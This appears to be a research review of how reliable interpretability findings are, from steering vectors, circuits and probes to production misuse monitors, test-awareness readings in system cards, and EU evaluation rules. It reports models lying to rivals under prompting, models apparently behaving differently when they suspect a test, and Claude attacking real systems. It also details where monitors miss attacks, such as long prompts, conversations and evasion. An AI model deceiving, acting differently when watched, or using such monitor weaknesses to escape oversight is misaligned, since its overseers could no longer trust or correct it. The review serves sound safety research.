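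Braun and colleagues found that agreement between examples helps predict whether steering works. In datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and had the reverse effect on fewer prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that vectors for these datasets converge faster as the sample grows. For most datasets, the vector from 150 examples had a similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500. Slow convergence may therefore be a warning sign, but eventual convergence is weak evidence of reliability.

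Changing the wording of the training prompts changed the steering vector's direction more than its effect. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors had similar average effects and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The circuits studied by Makou and colleagues also varied more in structure than in function.

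*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resist steering at normal strengths. Much stronger steering moved nearly all of them, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic. Similarity between vectors was a poor guide to which one would work. The dataset's own vector was the most accurate in only one of seven datasets, and in two the best vector had a negative cosine similarity with it. Some of the other vectors may have done better by chance, since the study picked the best of several for each dataset.

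A vector can also transfer well and still have little effect in some settings. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. They steered the models to mention the cue in their reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the share of responses that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA, another set of test questions. In Gemma-3 4B, the share barely changed on any of the three.

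The source of the vector mattered much less. A vector built from one cue or dataset worked about as well on another as a vector built specifically for that one, and four ways of constructing the vector gave similar results. On MMLU, steering Gemma-3 12B lowered the share of cue-following answers that didn't mention the cue from 31% to 5%, while the model followed the cue about as often as before. So the vector seems to have made the model mention the cue more often without making it rely on the cue more.

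Even these averages can hide failures on individual prompts. The reported change is the share of responses that began to mention the cue minus the share that stopped. A gain of 10 points could mean that 10% of responses improved and none got worse, or that 30% improved and 20% got worse. In several experiments by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, a large number of responses improved and a similarly large number got worse.

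## What tests should a mechanistic claim pass before others rely on it?

A finding can pass one stability test and fail another, as the steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat did. Several papers since 2024 propose standards for testing and reporting mechanistic findings, and a few have checked how well existing work meets them. Most of these standards address variation within one dataset, and none specifies how many templates are needed to support a claim about a whole task.

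### A minimum for structural stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a circuit repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets, then report the average Jaccard index and how much the circuit error varies. They suggest calling the circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, and otherwise adding a warning about its structure. They call this threshold tentative and don't derive it.

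Following the rule takes little compute with fast methods such as EAP-IG, and it reveals a fault that a single circuit diagram doesn't show. The rule is also strict. Méloux and colleagues report bootstrap results for eight of their nine combinations of task and model, and only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small, which has one edge, would have qualified. The threshold is hardest to meet for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a circuit of eight gives an index of 7/9, or 0.78, while replacing one in a hundred gives 99/101, or 0.98.

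One objection is that the rule rejects circuits that differ but work alike. Pythia-1.4B's copying circuits fell far short of 0.8, yet they mostly worked on each other's words. Méloux and colleagues concede that a measure that weights edges by importance might reveal a stable functional core. One such measure adds up the smaller of each edge's two scores and divides that total by the sum of the larger scores. In the earlier six-edge example, the two circuits had an index of 0.50 because a tiny difference in score determined each circuit's third edge. The weighted measure, applied to all six edges without a cutoff, gives 3.32/3.68, or 0.90.

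A stable artefact can also pass the rule. Resampling the original IOI prompts cannot expose S2 Hacking, because "Mary" never appears twice in them. A circuit can also recur in every sample because the model uses the same MLP blocks for nearly everything. Detecting these cases requires different prompts and baseline comparisons, since a higher threshold would still let them through.

### Scores for settings and paraphrases

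Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to vary their settings and the strength of the corruption, and to disclose when a mechanism appears only under some of these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things to evaluate: stability, faithfulness, completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. It measures sensitivity to settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average.

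Researchers should report sensitivity for both a circuit's error and its structure, because one can look stable while the other varies. Across the seven settings that Méloux and colleagues tried on Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuit error ranged from 19% to 41%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.96. Without the setting that scored 41%, the sensitivity would be 0.05, and the method would look very stable. But among the remaining settings, overlap with the median circuit fell as low as 0.086.

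For paraphrases, Barez and colleagues score how consistent an intervention's effect s is across rewordings of the same input:

consistency = 1 − (variance of s) / (mean of s²)

They average this over inputs. A score of 1 means the effect is identical for every paraphrase of an input. Suppose an intervention has an effect of 0.9 on four paraphrases and no effect on the fifth. The mean of s² is 0.648 and the variance is 0.1296, so the score is 0.80. If the effect is always either absent or present at full size, the score equals the share of paraphrases on which it is present. The formula also ignores the sign of the effect, so an intervention that has the same reversed effect on every paraphrase of an input scores 1. Researchers should report the average effect and the share of failures alongside the score.

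Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for their measures may lack a theoretical basis and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. Their table of priorities lists robustness to paraphrasing for circuits and steering vectors, but for probes it lists only random seeds and the training sample. Under completeness, they also ask for probes to cover different distributions. Truth probes often fail on reworded statements, so the stability test for probes should include paraphrases too.

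### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned common assumptions about circuits into statistical tests. Each test rejects a null hypothesis if the data are too unlikely under it. They tried the tests on two synthetic circuits, whose workings were known in advance, and on four that researchers had discovered. Two of the discovered circuits were for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. The other two, in much smaller transformers, were for Induction, which is continuing a repeated sequence, and Docstring, which is supplying the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

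| Test | Null hypothesis | Discovered circuits that did well |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | None |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains is unrelated to the model's score | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge, over 90% of the time | Induction, Docstring |
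| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time | IOI and Greater-Than, against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges; Induction and Docstring, against those with 30% |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | All four, against random circuits drawn from the rest of the model |

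For the minimality test, irrelevant edges come from random paths that the researchers add to the circuit and then remove.

A circuit passes each of the first three tests if the data do not reject the null hypothesis, and does well on the last two if the data do reject it. The synthetic circuits behaved as expected. Of the discovered circuits, IOI and Greater-Than failed all three strict tests, although both did far better than random circuits.

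Failing minimality is the least serious of these faults, because a circuit with unnecessary edges can still correctly identify what the model uses. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Failing equivalence is more serious for anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict the model's behavior.

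A bad circuit is also more likely to pass the strict tests when the dataset is small. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 70% of prompts, so the two are not equivalent. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test rejects the null hypothesis only if the circuit outperforms the model on at least 17 prompts or at most 3, so the circuit would pass about 89% of the time. With 200 prompts, it would pass only about 10% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a bad circuit. A researcher who reports a pass should therefore report how large a difference the test could have detected.

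In their necessity tests on IOI and Greater-Than, overwriting the whole model's activations with those from corrupted prompts reduced performance less than overwriting only the circuit's. This pattern disappeared when they overwrote the activations with zeros instead. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit can therefore depend on how the researcher removed it, which calls for caution in using the drop to measure necessity.

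All these tests used the kinds of prompts on which the circuits were originally studied. Passing the tests would support a claim about those kinds of prompts, but a circuit could pass every test and still fail on a new template.

### Baselines from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can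 learn which words go with good reviews.

The paper recommends comparing the results with the same analysis on a randomised version of the network. If the method produces a circuit that is just as stable in the random network, stability is not evidence of a learned mechanism. Baselines that need less compute include shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer. Noël used randomly labelled directions for test awareness as a baseline of this kind.

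The baseline needs few repetitions. If the real result beats all B random ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so beating 20 random networks gives 1/21, or about 0.048. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because beating a random network only rules out explanations that need no training. A probe that detects prompt format in a trained model would probably pass this test.

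The baseline also doesn't settle which of several good explanations is right. The paper attributes much of the field's instability to this problem, which more data cannot fix. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits. Nobody can list them all for a large model, but a researcher can at least report the different circuits found in repeated searches and whether each works. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from these requirements. That seems reasonable as long as nobody later cites an exploratory result as a tested one.

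### Frozen and refitted truth probes

Jayabahu recommended in September 2026 that researchers score one frozen direction under every condition and report the results beside those from probes refitted to each condition. This helps keep researchers from mistaking a change in the probe for a change in the model.

Jayabahu also compared pairs of system prompts that made Llama-3.1-8B lie to rivals at nearly the same rate. The refitted probes' AUCs differed by a median of 0.335 within a pair, while the frozen probe's differed by 0.025.

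A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took a probe from the game in which the prompt states the secret value and applied it where Gemma-2-9B had to work the value out. Its AUC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The two scores are most useful together. If the frozen probe still works but the refitted ones vary, the variation probably comes from the fitting. If both fail, the information may be missing or may be at another layer or token.

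Jayabahu also recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts, varying the symbols that stand for each answer, and reporting the rate of lying separately for each true value. Separate rates reveal models whose answers don't depend on the true value. For example, a model that always tells rivals "0" gives a false answer about half the time, so its overall rate looks like partial deception.

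Every score should also come with a measure of uncertainty. With 150 test trials split evenly between the two true values, an AUC of 0.875 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.93. Jayabahu could not give such intervals for the main results because the exact counts were not kept. The training and test trials also came from random splits of the same prompts, so most of the results don't show how well the probes work on new templates. In one smaller test, a probe trained on two templates reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two others, but all four templates required the same comparison of numbers.

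### Counting templates instead of prompts

Dividing prompts at random between training and test sets makes a dataset look more varied than it is. A script can fill one template with thousands of names, but if the circuit works because of a feature of the template, all of those prompts share that feature. Each new prompt adds evidence for a claim about these prompts, but evidence for a claim about a task should be measured by the number of templates tested.

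Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few towns. Their standard correction, which none of the papers discussed here applies to circuits or probes, is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If the template makes no difference, ρ is 0 and every prompt counts in full. If all prompts from a template give the same result, ρ is 1 and each template counts once.

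Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, 200 from each of five templates, and the correlation ρ between results within a template is 0.5. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5 gives an effective sample size of about ten independent prompts. Adding more prompts from the same templates would hardly increase it.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.5) |
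|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95.2 |

With a coefficient of variation of 1, the typical error in an edge's average effect is 3% of its size if the 1,000 prompts are independent, but 32% if they carry only as much information as ten independent prompts. The value of 0.5 for ρ is only an illustration, and researchers can estimate ρ from their own results as the share of the variance that lies between templates, though the estimate will be rough with five templates. They can also bootstrap whole templates instead of prompts, so that the spread of the bootstrap estimates reflects the choice of templates.

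The number of templates also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish, even if the circuit works on all of them. By the bound given earlier for new templates, fifteen successes out of fifteen still allow a failure rate of up to about 18% at 95% confidence, because a circuit that fails on 18% of templates has about a 5% chance (0.82^15) of working on all fifteen. If one of the fifteen fails, the upper limit rises to 28%. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more at the same confidence takes 59 templates without a failure.

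Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on six changes to their agreement template, and it did poorly on one. If those six had been a random sample of possible changes, the failure rate could be as high as 58%. But the researchers chose them to answer particular questions, so even this wide limit doesn't strictly apply. A better sample would come from sentences that people actually write, or from templates written by several people who haven't seen the circuit.

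### Claims that something is absent

Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence unless the same test can find one that is known to exist. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for attention heads that carry a requested operation, such as addition, in a form that works in another prompt. The study separates four results that researchers often combine:

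- Removing the head damages the behaviour.
- A probe can read the relevant information from the head.
- Restoring the head's activation repairs the damage.
- Moving the activation to another prompt makes the model do the first prompt's operation.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads made right answers about clock times roughly 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other tasks. Restoring one of them at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely. An activation from another subtraction prompt had a slightly larger effect, so the head carried something general about the prompt rather than addition itself. In the cases that were fully tested, Quirke found no head that cleanly transferred its prompt's operation.

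A researcher would need a matched positive control to conclude that no such head exists. Quirke's method did detect a known task direction when the prompt left the task open, and the direction raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which is the harder condition the heads were tested in. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the heads lack a transferable operation.

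A count of zero also needs an upper confidence limit. Quirke added a direction for the opposite operation while Qwen evaluated expressions like (a + b) × c, and the model gave the opposite operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. The two-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/32), or 10.9%, which is below the 30% threshold Quirke had set in advance for a large effect. The result rules out a large effect for that direction and kind of prompt, but not a small effect or an effect from a different direction.

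### What replications have found

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model can answer with the fact ("Apple") or copy the false answer ("Google"). Ortu and colleagues found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%, because these heads suppress copying.

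Most of the original findings held up, even though the dataset had a serious flaw. GPT-2 small could produce the correct fact for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had said the model could do so for all of them. Dotsinski and colleagues corrected the data and then changed the prompts. Among answers that gave either the fact or the false statement, the table shows the share that gave the fact.

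| Prompt | Before the intervention | After |
|---|---|---|
| Begins "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Begins "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Begins "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Begins "Redefine" and ends with a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question ("What company developed iPhone?") had about as much effect as the intervention on its own. The 94.0% figure also overstates the result, because about a third of those prompts got some other answer after the intervention.

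The result also depended on subject matter. More than half the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". The intervention made most answers factual only on those subjects and on internet and telecoms. In Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the most influential heads Dotsinski and colleagues could find raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Thousands of prompts followed one pattern, so the original study provided strong evidence about that pattern but little about how models choose between facts and context in general.

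In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that reruns a project's code and compares the results with the project's claims. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, most often a missing test of statistical significance.

These percentages don't mean that 90% of published findings are wrong, because people produced only ten of the projects and AI agents produced the other twenty. A project also failed if any one check failed in any of three runs, and the checks included one for redundant code. The individual faults are more informative. One human-written repository had no code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook file that would not open. One agent reported a main correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had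 used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72. Another agent wrote that its results strongly supported an IOI circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the model's.

The system found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, plus 51 that they had missed. People needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, so checks like these are practical even without automation. But rerunning the same code on the same prompts can confirm a claim only for those prompts. The replication by Dotsinski and colleagues was more useful because they also changed the prompts.

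Replications can also conflict for reasons that neither study reveals. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose records that trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time.

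### Matching tests to claims

The tests a claim needs depend on how much the claim covers. The last column shows who proposed each test. No source matches tests to kinds of claim this way, so the matches are inferred from the evidence above, as are the entries marked "inference".

| Test | These prompts | A task | A detector | An absence | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Needed | Needed, by template | Needed, by template | Needed | Méloux and colleagues; by template, inference |
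| Other settings | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Méloux and colleagues, Barez and colleagues |
| Random baselines | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helpful | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Shi and colleagues |
| Held-out templates | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Lan and colleagues for new distributions; counting templates, inference |
| Crossed confounders | Not needed | Needed if a cue always goes with the answer | Needed | Helpful | Jayabahu |
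| Transfer without refitting | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not applicable | Jayabahu for probes; for circuits, inference |
| Positive control | Not needed | Not needed | Needed if silence counts as evidence | Needed | Quirke |
| Released code and data | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Bai and colleagues |
| Independent replication | Helpful | Needed, on new templates | Needed, on new data | Needed | Lan and colleagues; new templates and data, inference |

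A detector needs a positive control if people will take a negative result as evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, a deception probe that flags nothing is reassuring only if it has flagged known lies of a similar kind.

Lan and colleagues warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality, and a failed test doesn't always refute a claim. If a circuit changes with every sample but each version works on held-out templates, the researcher can still claim to have found a set of parts sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that it is the model's only circuit for the task.

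## Which safety decisions can rest on these findings, and what must be shown for each?

AI companies already use interpretability findings in their safety work, and how stable a finding needs to be depends on the decision. A finding used as a lead for an investigation can be unreliable, because investigators look for other evidence before they act on it. A monitor that screens a deployed model's traffic needs known error rates on the prompts it will screen. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous property needs the strongest evidence, because a probe that fails on a new prompt format gives the same negative result as it would if the model were safe.

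### Leads for an investigation

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on near-term safety work. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what they write. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved, sometimes by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know why.

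A tool that is often wrong can still help researchers find the cause of unexpected model behavior, as long as its suggestions are easy to check. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool that translates activations into text helped researchers trace unexpected replies in Russian to malformed fine-tuning data. Anyone with access to that data can check whether the examples are malformed. If only one lead in five is right and each takes a day to check, finding a real cause would still take only about five days on average.

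A company needs stronger evidence if it publishes such an explanation as the cause of an incident. If it blames malformed training data for a model's replies in Russian, for example, it should show that the replies stop when it retrains the model without that data.

### Probes that monitor traffic

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. At Anthropic, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of production monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

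Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed error rates for probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds using short prompts only. They also tested the probes on long prompts, near the model's limit of about a million tokens.

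The table compares three of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read and classified each prompt. The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The selected probe, which the researchers chose for further study, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| Test prompts | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
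|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
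| Conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

On long prompts, the linear and attention probes raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the attacks. A developer who measured only the false alarm rate would have thought the probes worked well.

Using the highest score instead of an average can cause the opposite problem, false alarms, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. If each of 900,000 windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000, or 59%. One of Google's other designs, which used the highest-scoring tokens, flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe kept both kinds of error low without any long prompts in its training data. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short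 ones.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks in conversations, and Kramár and colleagues say their work does not fully solve the problems of multi-turn prompts or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor. Some of the rates are also imprecise. Every false-alarm rate for harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be 7 out of 61, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 22%. The figures come from test sets rather than Gemini's live traffic, and none of the nine sets isolates the effect of language.

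Google also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model reviews the uncertain ones. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. But the language model never receives prompts that the probe scores very low, so a cascade can't correct a probe that is confidently wrong about a new format.

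### What a rise in false alarms costs

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. Then a popular coding tool starts wrapping users' requests in a new template. The monitor still catches 90% of harmful requests, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The table assumes that reviewers can check 10,000 flagged requests a day, chosen at random.

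| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests that reviewers find | 826 | 89 |

The monitor flags as many requests as before, but the reviewers find about a ninth as many harmful ones. The developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then probably miss more harmful requests.

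If only a tenth of the traffic used the new template, the overall false-alarm rate would be just 0.19%, but more than half of the about 19,000 false alarms a day would come from that tenth. Developers should therefore measure the rate separately for each major format.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate for a prompt format is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test 2,995 independent harmless prompts in that format and get no false alarms. Prompts that share a template are not independent, so a developer using them would need more.

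How much a false alarm matters depends on how the developer responds to it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed certain queries to a less capable model instead of refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The share of sessions with false alarms was lower, since some of the triggers were correct. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a deliberately wide safety margin on cybersecurity, so the classifiers still block some harmless uses.

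A published catch rate also depends on what the developer compares the monitor with. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't use a probe. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. In Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

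The 78% excludes harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses, so the method could catch a higher or lower share of all harmful conversations. On ten million conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable for a preliminary check, especially as each assessment includes a priority score for human review.

### Internal readings in system cards

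Developers also use interpretability findings to judge how far to trust their own safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests of the model. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this belief was connected to something the model chose to do.

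Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, and in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

This omission makes the audit hard to interpret. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of the transcripts where it does not suspect a test and in 0.5% of the others. The audit's average would be about 1.4%, but the rate in ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test, might be closer to 2%. Comparing the two groups of transcripts could also mislead, because the scenarios that look like tests may differ in other ways. A better experiment would change the model's suspicion while keeping the scenario the same.

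A reading of this kind also needs a baseline from ordinary use. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool that translates activations into text found signs of test awareness at a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% on ordinary traffic. A reading of 6% would therefore be weak evidence of test awareness. The readings also changed as expected when researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is better evidence that the tool was detecting awareness and not just the format of a test.

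The rise from 32% to 43% could reflect a change in the models, in the tools, or in how well the tools work on each model. In Noël's probe results, the choice of wording could reverse the trend across model sizes, which is a reason to be careful with such comparisons.

### Does a useful tool need a stable mechanism?

Many of these applications don't require researchers to know how the model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to trying to solve safety problems directly and measuring its progress empirically. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

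The case for this approach is strong when researchers can check the outcomes. If a probe catches attacks in new formats and rarely flags harmless prompts, it doesn't matter much whether another training run would produce a different direction. Google tried 100 random starting points for each probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. This is a reasonable way to build a detector if the final test uses separate data, though it would be poor evidence that the direction is unique.

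Outcomes are harder to check when harmful cases are rare. In the example above, the monitor misses 100 harmful requests a day among almost ten million it doesn't flag, or one in 100,000. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged requests at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. They can measure false alarms by reviewing flagged requests, but they will learn much less about misses.

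If nobody has seen the feared behaviour, researchers have to use a substitute. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. But a monitor that catches simulated attacks may miss real ones, for the same reasons that a probe trained on role-play can miss other forms of deception.

Knowing the mechanism could help in these cases. If researchers could show that a model can't deceive without using a particular signal, they would have reason to expect a probe for that signal to work on kinds of deception they had never seen. Current probes lack this evidence. Jayabahu's probe detected the true value in a lying model almost perfectly, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction hardly ever made the model tell the truth.

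### Claims that a model is safe

When a probe flags nothing, the reassurance this gives depends on how often the probe misses real problems. Results for Google's linear probe on attacks and ordinary coding requests show how much this can vary with format. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 prompts are attacks.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks not flagged | 14 | 99 |
| Harmless prompts not flagged | 891 | 896 |
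| Share of unflagged prompts that are attacks | 1.5% | 10.0% |

When a short prompt isn't flagged, the chance that it is an attack falls from 10% to 1.5%, but for long prompts the chance barely changes.

A claim about a whole model is harder to support because researchers may have no confirmed examples of the dangerous property. They can train a model to have the property and see whether a probe detects it, but most of the test-awareness probes that Donnelly and colleagues checked this way did little better than chance. If such a probe detected no test awareness in a new model, that would be almost no evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

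The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Developers should also say in advance what result would change their decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticizes Anthropic's biology tests on this point, though those tests don't examine the model's internals. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have crossed it, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A developer using probes will likewise be tempted to explain away a high reading if it hasn't already decided what reading would delay a release.

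For now, a probe that detects nothing can add to other evidence of safety but can't replace it. Anthropic's risk assessment, for example, depends on that other evidence. In September 2026, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What the EU asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's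 safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that developers who sign the code must have independent external evaluators test their models. They can claim an exemption if they can't find a qualified evaluator, or if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

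External evaluators could make evidence from probes much stronger by writing prompts in formats that the developer hasn't seen. The exemption for similar models is less suitable for internal findings, because two models can have similar benchmark scores but different activations. A probe that worked on the first model would need new tests on the second.

The usual scientific standards for evaluations also apply to probes. A probe is internally valid if it detects the property rather than the prompt format, and externally valid if its error rates hold on the prompts the deployed model receives. Its results are reproducible if another team gets the same results from the same data and method. Reproducing results from a company's own monitors is difficult because outsiders can't see the model's activations or its users' prompts. Kramár and colleagues partly address this by also testing their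 probe designs on open models and public datasets, where other researchers can repeat the work.
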